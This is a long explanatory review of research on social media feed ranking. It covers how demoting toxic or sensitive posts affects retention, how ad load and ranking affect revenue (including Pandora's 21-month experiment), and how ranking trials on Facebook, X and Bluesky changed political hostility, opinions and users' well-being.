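Cunningham separates low-quality content, such as clickbait, scams and misleading headlines, from sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and extremely partisan politics. Both kinds tend to get more engagement than average. Demoting low-quality posts usually helps retention, but demoting sensitive posts often hurts it.

The difference makes sense if people return for what they expect to find. A misleading headline leads readers to expect something the article doesn't contain. An angry political post gives readers the anger they came for, and some of them will return the next day to follow the argument. The trade-off model fits both patterns if quality and sensitivity correlate differently with retention.

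Cunningham estimates that sensitive content usually changes retention by 0.1% or less, which is small but similar to many gains teams celebrate. He gives no published data for that figure. The most direct public evidence is an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*.

The researchers recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension described to them only as a possible improvement to social media. For two weeks, the extension only recorded what people did. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts, comments and replies from 391 of them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. A classifier scored each text, and the extension hid anything that about three in ten human raters would have called toxic. Other posts moved up to fill the space, usually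 before the user could notice. The average toxicity of what these people saw fell by 73%.

| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of content hidden | 4.9% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Time per day | −9.2% | no clear change | −6.8% |
| Sessions per day | no clear change | −24% | −22% |
| Posts and comments loaded | −23% | no clear change | no clear change |

The last row includes the hidden posts, so hiding alone can't explain the fall on Facebook. People also opened fewer comment sections on Facebook and Twitter. They spent 1.8 minutes more each day on other social networks and messaging services, mostly on social media sites such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic posts when others don't may therefore lose users to competitors, while a rule that applied to every platform might reduce the loss for each.

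Cunningham found an earlier version of the study hard to believe. It estimated that filtering out the most toxic 7% of Facebook content had reduced the amount people viewed by 20%, or almost three views for each hidden post. He also thought the effects over time looked very weak, and he wasn't persuaded that the result was free of bias from people dropping out of the two groups at different rates.

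The 2025 version deals better with the second problem than the first. About 91% of people in the group with hidden posts stayed until the end, compared with 87.5% of the control group, a difference that isn't statistically significant. But the Facebook estimate is now even more surprising, since hiding 4.9% of content went with a 23% fall in the amount loaded. The 9% fall in time spent is easier to believe. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues allowed for each person behaving similarly from day to day, their combined engagement measure for the three platforms was significant only at the 10% level, although the result for Facebook alone was significant at 5%. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still conclude in a May 2026 revision that platforms face a trade-off between toxicity and engagement.

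Experiments that demoted hostile posts on X have had mixed effects on how much time people spent there. In one, a language model flagged hostile political posts and a browser extension moved them down the feed. The Decoder reports that people with these feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. Stray and colleagues demoted toxic posts too, but found that people spent more time on X. Their ranker also promoted posts with personal stories, compassion or careful reasoning, which may have given people something better to read. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

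Users may not be worse off when engagement falls. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also showed posts to 4,120 people in an online survey. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though reading them took time and earned them nothing. But there were signs that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts than similar neutral ones. Swearing had no such effect, and people found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. The term "toxic" therefore covers some posts that people are curious about but would rather avoid, and others that they enjoy.

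Some content, such as misinformation, is both low-quality and sensitive. False stories disappoint readers who learn they are false, which should drive people away. But many false stories are about partisan politics, race or vaccines and support what the reader already believes. A company that demotes misinformation therefore can't assume that retention will rise, even though retention usually rises when companies demote clickbait.

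### Rankers that use language models

Language models can read a post before anyone reacts to it, so they are useful for judging quality and following users' instructions. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a system that lets people say in ordinary language what they want from their feed. It keeps a profile of their likes and dislikes, then removes posts that match the dislikes or ranks them lower. The system was tested on adults in the United States and Canada for several months, long enough for the novelty to wear off. Users dismissed 1.7% fewer posts and disliked 2.7% fewer. Suggestion buttons alone raised clicks on the controls by 3.3% but didn't significantly improve the feed, so how much people use a control is a poor measure of whether it works.

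The clearest recent gain in retention came from a more conventional use of a language model. LinkedIn trained one on the posts members had interacted with and used it to find posts from outside a member's network, leaving the final ranking unchanged. According to *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025), daily users rose by 0.23%, with larger overall benefits for new members and people with few connections. The gain is more than seven times the rise in sessions from Meta's survey model, though the two companies measured different things on different products. Better engagement prediction can evidently still raise retention, so a team that proposes a quality signal has to compete for staff with such projects.

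## What ranking choices do to revenue

A platform that gains daily users, as LinkedIn did with its language model, earns more only if those users see advertisements that companies will pay for. Advertising revenue is the product of four numbers:

revenue = users × time per user × advertisements per minute × price per advertisement

An analyst can also count posts viewed instead of time spent, and advertisements per post instead of per minute. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, makes the usual commercial case for engaging posts, which is that people who like what they see at login stay longer and so see more advertisements. But a ranking change that increases time spent can reduce posts viewed, advertisements per post, or advertisements per minute.

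Suppose a platform that places advertisements between posts starts to rank long videos higher. Someone watching longer videos sees fewer advertisements per minute.

| | Before | After two weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 10 million | 10 million | 10.4 million |
| Minutes per user | 30 | 33 | 33 |
| Advertisements per minute | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Price per thousand advertisements | $5 | $5 | $5 |
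| Revenue per day | $1,500,000 | $1,452,000 | $1,510,000 |

After two weeks, the feed ranking team can report 10% more viewing time, but the advertising team's revenue is down $48,000 a day. The change makes up for that loss only if it eventually brings in about 3.3% more users, and nobody can know at the launch review whether it will. A worse feed can also show more advertisements for a while, as happened when Facebook tested a feed without ranking in 2018.

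The price depends on the other three numbers. If advertisers' budgets stay the same and the platform shows 10% more advertisements, the average price will probably fall. An experiment on 1% of users adds too few advertisements to affect the price, so its results can overstate what the company would earn by launching the change to everyone.

### Fitting advertisements between posts

Every advertisement takes a position that a post could have had. The advertising team gets the revenue that day. If users tire of the advertisements and open the app less often, the loss comes months later and counts against the growth team.

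X's code ranks ordinary posts and places advertisements in separate steps. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in January 2026 to publish the code that selects both, according to PPC Land, and the advertising part followed in May. *For You Algorithm Deep Dive* (2026), a guide to that release, explains that the software fetches advertisements alongside candidate posts but ranks the posts by predicted user actions, none of which measures revenue. A separate module then inserts the advertisements. It reads safety labels on the surrounding posts, checks each possible position against the order of the feed, and keeps advertisements away from posts that exceed a "brand safety" threshold.

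Under this arrangement, the advertising team can't raise a post's rank to increase revenue. The two teams still have to agree on the ad load, which is the number of positions given to advertisements. To set it well, they need to know how many users each extra advertisement will eventually drive away.

### Pandora's 21-month experiment

The clearest public measurement of that delayed cost comes from Pandora, an American internet radio service that plays ads between songs. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners that ran from June 2014 to April 2016.

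Pandora normally interrupted the music four times an hour, alternating between one and two advertisements per break. The experiment tested three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements in each. Each of the nine combinations went to 1% of listeners, and another 10% kept the normal schedule. People stayed in the same group throughout, and new listeners joined the groups at random.

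The schedules allowed 3 to 12 advertisements an hour, but the range listeners received was narrower. Pandora often had no suitable advertisement for a given listener, and it changed the schedule only in its mobile apps, which accounted for about 80% of listening. The researchers therefore based their estimates on the average number of advertisements each group actually received. The table compares the two extreme groups with the control group in the final month.

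| Group | Advertisements per hour | Hours listened | Days active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest advertisements | 2.7 | +1.8% | +1.7% |
| Normal schedule | 3.6 | – | – |
| Most advertisements | 5.0 | −2.9% | −2.6% |

The results for the nine groups fell almost on a straight line. Each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening by 2.08% (with a margin of error of 0.23 percentage points) and active days by 1.91%. The effect depended on the total number of advertisements per hour, although listeners slightly preferred more frequent, shorter breaks.

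The loss grew for a year and levelled off after 12 to 15 months. Goli and colleagues calculate that an experiment of a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, by Goli, Reiley and Zhang, reports a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, in which listening again took more than a year to settle.

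Most of the lost listening came from people who stopped using Pandora or used it on fewer days. Only about 18% came from shorter listening on the days they did use it, so a team tracking only time per session would have missed most of the loss. Goli and colleagues suggest that something outside the app, such as the length of a commute, often determines how long a session lasts.

Pandora could not have learned this from ordinary records. When the researchers compared listeners within the control group, their estimates of the listening lost per extra advertisement ranged from 3.5% to 11.5%, depending on the method. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an advertisement. Heavy listeners reach those limits and then hear fewer advertisements, which makes it look as if fewer advertisements cause heavy listening.

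It is harder to say whether the extra advertisements were worth it, because Pandora's agreement with the researchers ruled out a full cost-benefit analysis, but the published figures allow a rough one. Adding one advertisement to the usual 3.6 raises the ad load by 27.6%. After the full 2.08% fall in listening, listeners would still hear 25% more advertisements in total. If the price per advertisement stayed the same, advertising revenue would also rise by 25%, and the delayed cost would look small.

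That is a big assumption, because Pandora filled only about 69% of the available ad slots on its normal schedule, so it was shorter of advertisers than of slots. A group of 1% of listeners could draw on advertisers from the whole service, but giving everyone more slots would have required new advertisers or lower prices.

Some listeners also paid to avoid the advertisements. Each extra advertisement per hour raised the share with a $4.99 monthly subscription by about 0.14 percentage points, which brought in less than a cent per listener a month. It raised the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points, so Pandora lost more than two listeners for each subscriber it gained. Goli and colleagues warn that increasing advertising equally for everyone might be too costly. People aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those under 25 to respond by subscribing, while younger people were more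 likely to leave.

Radio is a poor guide to the size of the effect on a social feed, because a Pandora listener has to sit through an advertisement, while someone on Instagram can scroll past it in a second. Goli and colleagues also cite a study of a search engine in which more prominent advertising increased use, perhaps because the advertisements were useful. The delay before the effect appears seems more likely to carry over to social feeds. Facebook's removal of quality terms from its ranking also looked good after a month and bad after two years.

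### Twitter's formula for video and text

Twitter soon used Pandora's method to decide how much of the screen to give to video, according to *Some Quick Thoughts On Experimentation And Optimization* (Cohn, 2024). Cohn had managed a team working on experiments at Twitter.

Twitter wanted people to watch more video because it expected this to improve retention and bring in more revenue from the ads that play before videos. In 2016 it tested larger videos against the existing size. Engagement with video rose and engagement with text fell. The result met the launch criteria, so Twitter launched the larger videos. A year later, managers asked for another test of bigger videos. Cohn realised that comparing two sizes a year would be a slow way to find the best one.

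In 2018 he read an early version of the Pandora paper. Twitter's staff then tested several video sizes and fitted a line to the results, as Pandora had done with advertisements. This gave executives what Cohn calls a "formula" for trading off video space against text space.

Cohn doesn't publish the formula's numbers, but invented ones show how it would work. Suppose each 10% increase in the size of videos adds 4% to engagement with video and takes 1% from engagement with text. An executive who wants 20% more engagement with video can see that videos must be 50% larger and that engagement with text will fall by 5%. The teams can then argue about whether that loss is acceptable, since both already know how large it is.

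The formula was cruder than Pandora's. Cohn says it rested on only a few data points, so it would be risky to apply it to sizes much larger than those tested. It also measured engagement, while Twitter wanted video for revenue and retention. If people watched the larger videos but gradually came back less often, the formula would have led to the wrong decision even though it was accurate.

A trade-off between two metrics can also obscure the effect on a third. In 2019 Twitter wanted more conversation, and Cohn helped ranking engineers raise the weight on predicted replies relative to predicted likes. They found that tweets with a high chance of a reply and a low chance of a like tended to attract many reports. Staff struggled to balance three metrics by eye, so they built a tool to find weights that kept replies and likes high without increasing reports.

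### Meta's results for 2026

Meta's quarterly results give company-wide figures for some of the terms in the revenue equation. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $63.06 billion, 26% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). The number of advertisements shown rose 10% and the average price rose 14%. (Operating profit fell, partly because of legal settlements, as Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports.)

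Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said the quarter's ranking launches raised time spent on Reels, Instagram's short videos, by more than 4% (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*). The increase came partly from better data on viewing time and partly from a model that ranks a sequence of videos together, unlike X's ranker, which scores each post separately. Time per Instagram user also reached a record.

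Meta also improved its ranking of advertisements. According to VectorShift's (2026) summary of the second-quarter call, new advertising models increased clicks on Facebook advertisements by 8.3% and conversions (purchases or other actions that advertisers want) by 15.7%. This kind of ranking can raise the price of an advertisement without increasing the time people spend scrolling.

None of these figures measures how much revenue the feed's ranking produced. The 4% applies to Reels, and some of that extra time may have come from other parts of Instagram. If Reels made up 40% of time on the app and half of the extra viewing replaced time elsewhere in the app, total time would rise by only 0.8%. Time on Reels may also earn less than time elsewhere. PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains* quotes Li as saying that growth in "lower-monetizing surfaces and regions"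 held back the average price in the second quarter.

In that quarter the number of advertisements rose 14%, which Li attributed to engagement, more users and changes in ad load, without saying how much each contributed. She said the rise in price came from better advertising performance, the economy and exchange rates. An outsider therefore can't tell how much Meta earned by ranking posts better and how much by showing more advertisements per post. The difference matters because the Pandora result suggests that a higher ad load adds revenue immediately, while the full harm may take a year to appear.

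Companies also choose which successes to mention to investors. A 4% gain in viewing time does not show whether ranking by another signal would have earned more, or whether the same users will be as active in two years.

### Advertisers who avoid harmful posts

Many large brands don't want their advertisements next to abuse, hoaxes or violence. A provocative post may keep people scrolling but lower what advertisers will pay, which gives the integrity team an argument that the advertising team will listen to.

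Software like X's weakens the argument. If it can move an advertisement two positions down, away from a hostile post, the company keeps the engagement and the sale. The company loses revenue only when a feed has so many hostile posts that no suitable position remains, or when a brand objects to the platform as a whole.

Brands have pulled advertising over harmful posts, with very different results. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech. Facebook told investors that month that its 100 largest advertisers supplied only 16% of its revenue, and its revenue for the next quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. At Twitter, by contrast, Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Large brands can evidently do more damage to a company that depends on them. But Musk had also cut staff and made many other changes since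 buying Twitter, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of harmful posts alone.

Public evidence is scarcest on how a particular safety change affects revenue. The published accounts of Facebook's changes to angry reactions, reshares and political posts describe effects on activity, sessions or the spread of false content, but don't quantify effects on revenue. The experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues comes closer, because people saw fewer advertisements when a browser extension hid toxic posts. It could not show whether advertisers would have paid more to appear in the cleaner feed.

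Even a tiny effect would matter to a company of Meta's size. Cunningham thinks sensitive content usually changes retention by 0.1% or less. If revenue fell in proportion, a 0.1% drop in retention would cost Meta about $63 million in advertising revenue a quarter. A 0.1% rise in the average ad price would cancel the loss.

A normal experiment would detect the first effect more easily than the second. The company can compare users with and without the safety change, but a brand that trusts the platform more will spend more on both groups, so the comparison misses the advertisers' response and makes the change look more expensive than it is. A company could learn more by making the change in some countries and comparing advertisers' spending there with spending elsewhere, although brands that set one budget for many countries would make the result less clear.

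## Whether feed ranking changes political hostility and opinion

Many critics worry about how hostile posts affect politics. Ranking could change which posts people see, how they feel about their political opponents, or what they think about policies and events. One effect can occur without the others. For example, if a provocative claim about local politics replaces a wedding photo at the top of a feed, the user sees more politics and may come to dislike the other party more without changing their mind about any policy.

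Researchers usually measure hostility with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Affective polarisation is the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and their warmth towards the other. In the 2023 Twitter audit, readers felt worse about the other side after seeing the political tweets that the ranking chose, but the audit measured immediate reactions to individual tweets. Other experiments have measured feelings and opinions after days or months on a different feed.

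### The 2020 trials on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. The trials covered more than 20,000 people on each platform. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues report the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). The chronological feed reduced time spent by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. On both platforms, people saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content.

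The researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes. The trials were large enough for that result to be informative. By the usual sample-size formula, an experiment with 10,000 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.04 standard deviations, though the trials could still have missed a smaller effect.

In a 2024 letter to Science, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that Facebook's ranked feed was unusual during the trial because the company's emergency measures after the election had reduced misinformation in it. They said this made the chronological feed look worse by comparison. One of these measures, a boost for high-quality news, began days after the vote, when the trial was about half over.

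This is a good reason not to conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation. The emergency measures could also have hidden an effect on polarisation, if the normal ranking makes people more hostile and the emergency version did not. But this would explain the whole result only if any effect of the first six weeks had faded before the final survey.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

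A chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. Facebook users with a chronological feed saw more politics but less incivility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only the number of hostile political posts people saw on X.

Researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 for an experiment on feed ranking. A browser extension left each person's feed unchanged for three days and then reranked it for seven. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight.

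The extension moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and added hostile posts from the participant's own political side in the other. The table compares each experiment's treatment group with its control group, using figures from an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
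|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards, in degrees | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Plausible range | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Both ranges for warmth nearly include zero, so either experiment alone would be weak evidence. The two together are more convincing because warmth rose when people saw fewer hostile posts and fell when they saw more. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

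Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of rising animosity in the United States. This gives a sense of their size, but the national trend has lasted for decades, while the researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment ended. By then, the effects on anger and sadness were no longer detectable.

The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents. It is weaker evidence against engagement ranking, because hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Political posts as a whole got more engagement than other posts, so an engagement-based feed might increase hostility mainly by showing people more politics.

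Stray and colleagues found a smaller effect over six months. Together, their five rankers reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the thermometer gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees. Two of the five had statistically significant effects individually. The ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced the index by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added credible news reduced it by 0.044. Participants also came to trust people in general slightly more, but the researchers detected no change in empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

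Luck could explain this result. The researchers chose ten main outcomes in advance, and if the rankers had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 40% (assuming the outcomes are independent). The result is more credible because all five rankers appeared to reduce polarisation and because Piccardi and colleagues found something similar. But the 1.5 and 2.1 degrees aren't directly comparable, because the 2.1 is a change in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 is a change in the gap between feelings towards the two parties, which narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own.

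### X's algorithm switched on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

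The table shows the effect of each switch, in percentage points, compared with similar users who kept their old feed.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Viewed Ukraine's President Zelensky negatively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
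| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on all the measures of opinion about policy and current events, while switching it off had no statistically significant effect on any of them. People who switched to the ranked feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index combining these measures, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. Neither switch detectably changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

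The ranked feed contained more conservative posts and fewer posts from traditional news outlets than the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership can't fully explain why the ranked feed was more conservative.

They suggest that turning the algorithm off has little effect because people keep following the accounts it introduced to them. A user who follows a conservative activist after discovering them in the ranked feed will still see the activist's posts in the chronological feed. This could also help explain why the 2020 trials found no effect, since people on Facebook and Instagram had used ranked feeds for years.

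The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers collect the list of accounts they followed. The increase of 3.7 percentage points means that about one person in 27 followed a conservative account but would not have otherwise. The researchers also didn't switch the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people. People who had chosen the chronological feed may be easier or harder to influence than the majority, who used X's default.

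### Three feeds on Bluesky

X's ranking has many parts, and outsiders can't vary them one at a time. Bluesky lets anyone build a feed, so Brady and colleagues, in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), wrote their own rankers. They randomly gave 2,000 active users, all Democrats or Republicans, one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

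- a chronological feed
- a feed ranked by predicted engagement
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which started from predicted engagement but demoted political posts that were toxic or came from very frequent posters, and promoted constructive ones.

After the election, the engagement-based feed showed people 57.3% more political posts than the chronological feed did, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). The engagement-based feed also contained more toxic posts and more moral outrage.

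The diversified feed contained less of both than the engagement-based one. Kellogg Insight attributes this to giving extreme users less influence, without moderating content. But the researchers had set the ranker to demote toxic political posts, and one of the journal's referees pointed out that such an algorithm would reduce divisive content "almost mechanically". More surprisingly, the diversified feed showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement-based feed, even though it promoted them. Brady and colleagues think this is partly because many constructive posts also express outrage, and partly because very frequent posters write a lot of the constructive posts.

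People with the engagement-based feed thought users in their network disliked the other party more. They also thought other users found toxic posts less acceptable than those users really did. Brady suggests that toxic posts often come with a visible argument, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports a different result from four studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking led people to overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content, which made them more willing to post it themselves.

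The Bluesky trial provides less evidence about people's own hostility. The researchers planned to make partisan animosity a main outcome, but referees doubted that about 530 people per feed would be enough to detect an effect. One noted that an earlier experiment with 17,635 people had found effects of only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. The team made perceived animosity a main outcome instead. According to a referee's summary, the chronological feed also reduced users' own animosity, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

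Opinions hardly changed. Across six issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control, the average extremity of people's views differed by less than half a point out of 100 between the engagement-based and chronological feeds. Bluesky's users lean left, so this result may not apply to a platform where the two parties argue with each other more often.

Brady and colleagues also found no significant change in how often people liked, shared or posted divisive content. In reply to a referee, they said that for most kinds of content they could rule out only a fall of more than about 50% to 70% or a rise of more than about 100% to 175%. The engagement-based feed could therefore have made people 40% more likely to share moral outrage without the trial detecting it.

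### Why the results differ

Several of these results are compatible because the studies measured different things. On X, opinions about Trump and Ukraine changed, but feelings towards the parties did not. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings but not policy opinions. Headlines about whether "the algorithm" polarises people usually don't separate feelings from opinions.

The X trial and the much larger Facebook and Instagram trials could also easily have missed a change in affective polarisation as small as the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues report. Only 1,206 people in the X trial started on the chronological feed. With about 600 in each group, the usual formula gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier answers makes smaller effects detectable. All the results are consistent with an effect of 0.027 on every platform,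 or with no effect on some of them.

People also saw very different amounts of political content. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 32% of the posts people viewed were political, partly because the researchers excluded anyone whose feed had less than 5% political content. Facebook has said that political content makes up about 6% or less of its feed, though it may define political content more narrowly. Participants in the Piccardi experiment had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day. Those in the six-month experiment used it for about three minutes a day on a computer, and the extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones.

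The rankings differed by platform and year. Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in the autumn of 2020, around the time of its trial. When Gauthier and colleagues ran their trial on X in 2023, X used an older ranker and weighted replies more heavily than in 2026, so X's current feed may have different political effects.

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people on a platform while everyone else's stayed the same. Changing everyone's feed could have a larger effect, because people who see fewer hostile posts may also write fewer. Suppose a new ranking reduces the hostile posts people see by 10%, and people respond to any such reduction by cutting the hostile posts they write by one fifth of that percentage. They would then write 2% fewer, which would reduce the number others see by another 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, until people saw 12.5% fewer hostile posts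 in total. An experiment on a few thousand users would measure only the first 10%.

Nobody knows whether a fifth is realistic, and the Bluesky results on posting are too imprecise to settle it. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did. They also think journalists and politicians would post differently if constructive posts reached more people. Political parties told Facebook in 2019 that they had adapted to its ranking by attacking their opponents more.

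### The case that the network matters more

Some researchers think the ranking formula matters less than whom people follow and what they choose to share. In 2020, academics working with Meta tested the chronological feed along with other changes, including reducing posts from politically like-minded sources, removing reshared posts, and removing political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. The result on reshares is striking because Facebook's own researchers had blamed reshares for spreading toxic posts and misinformation. The introduction to the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, concludes that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization".

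The measured effects are also small. A change of 1.5 or 2 degrees on a 100-point scale leaves most hostility untouched, and American polarisation was rising long before Facebook existed. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other attempts to reduce polarisation narrowed the thermometer gap by an average of 5.4 degrees. But most of those attempts were single sessions, and according to the review, their effects may not last or reach many people. A platform, by contrast, can apply a new ranking to all its users and keep it in place for years.

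A simulation also suggests that the network matters. In 2025, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam built a simple social network whose users were language models with the political profiles of real survey respondents. The users could post, repost and follow each other, and the platform had no personalised engagement ranking. Like-minded groups still formed, a few accounts received most of the attention, and highly partisan users gained an advantage.

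In the researchers' explanation, a partisan post attracts more reposts, which bring its author new followers, who then see and repost the author's next post. Partisan accounts can therefore become prominent even if no ranking formula favours them. When the researchers gave users a chronological feed, attention was spread more evenly, but extreme content gained a greater advantage.

This is a serious objection to the idea that turning off engagement ranking would fix political argument online. But the simulated platform still used popularity to some extent, since it was more likely to show users a stranger's post if it had many reposts. Language models may also exaggerate how partisan people are. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, write that checking such artificial societies against real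 collective behaviour remains an open problem.

For their own simulation, the researchers fitted a model to Italian users' retweets of politicians and news outlets on Twitter between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model estimates which posts each user sees, and another estimates whether the user retweets them. The researchers could then change the ranking while holding users' habits constant, or the reverse.

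Segregation in these simulations is high when politicians and outlets form groups that share followers within each group but few with other groups. Giving everyone a chronological feed reduced segregation in every simulation. Even when only 10% of users had one, segregation fell in 86% of simulations. Warning people about manipulative posts or prompting them to think about accuracy hardly changed it. In this model, ranking affected segregation more than these changes to users' behaviour did, although the warnings and prompts applied only to posts from untrustworthy sources.

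The model has limits that favour neither side. It can't create new connections, because it assumes nobody retweets an account they didn't retweet the month before. Its estimates of segregation correlated at only 0.61 with the real monthly figures. People who share more sources with their opponents may also still dislike those opponents just as much.

Laboratory evidence also suggests that ranking itself has an effect. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which combining personalised ranking with a reward for engagement made audiences more polarised and led people to consume more extreme content. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment in which a feed that favoured posts that appealed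 across party lines sometimes brought liberals' and conservatives' answers closer together. Neither experiment can show how large such effects would be among people who choose which accounts to follow and use a platform for years.

The effects of the network and the algorithm are also hard to separate on a real platform. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, some accounts appear in a chronological feed because an algorithm recommended them earlier. In a trial that turns ranking off but doesn't change which accounts people follow, part of the algorithm's effect would then look like the network's.

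## Whether feed ranking harms young users' well-being

Hostile political posts on X affected adults' moods only briefly, as far as researchers could detect. The concern for teenagers is slower effects, such as depression, anxiety or unhappiness with their bodies from years of use.

Feed ranking is only one possible cause of harm to young users' well-being. If a girl lingers on dieting videos, ranking may show her many more of them. Endless scrolling, notifications and public like counts could do harm even in a chronological feed. Social media use may also cut into sleep or expose teenagers to bullying in private messages. Each kind of study can test only some of these causes.

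| What researchers change or measure | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| People leave a platform or use it less | The effect of the whole platform, compared with whatever people do instead |
| One feature changes and the ranking stays the same | The effect of that feature |
| The order of posts changes and the features stay the same | The effect of ranking |
| Users describe their experiences in a survey | How common an experience is, but usually not its cause |
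| A test account records what the software recommends | What ranking can show someone, but not how a person would react |

### People who left Facebook or Instagram

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on leaving a platform, which took place before the 2020 US election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. Meta staff worked on the study, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

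The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups knew the study was about quitting, the results are less likely to reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted to hear.

Afterwards, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. On an index of the three answers, people who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations and people who left Instagram by 0.041. The average change was equivalent to about four people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook improvement was 22% of the average benefit of psychological treatments such as mindfulness training, and the Instagram improvement was 15%. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after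 the researchers adjusted for having tested 61 outcomes.

Women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 standard deviations in well-being from leaving Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group by age and sex. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. On Facebook, people over 35 benefited more than younger adults.

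The experiment can't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of the rest of the platform. Phone records from about a quarter of participants show that people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time, about 20 minutes a day, on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, which also rank by predicted behaviour. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with other apps, and it would not detect any harm that Instagram shares with them.

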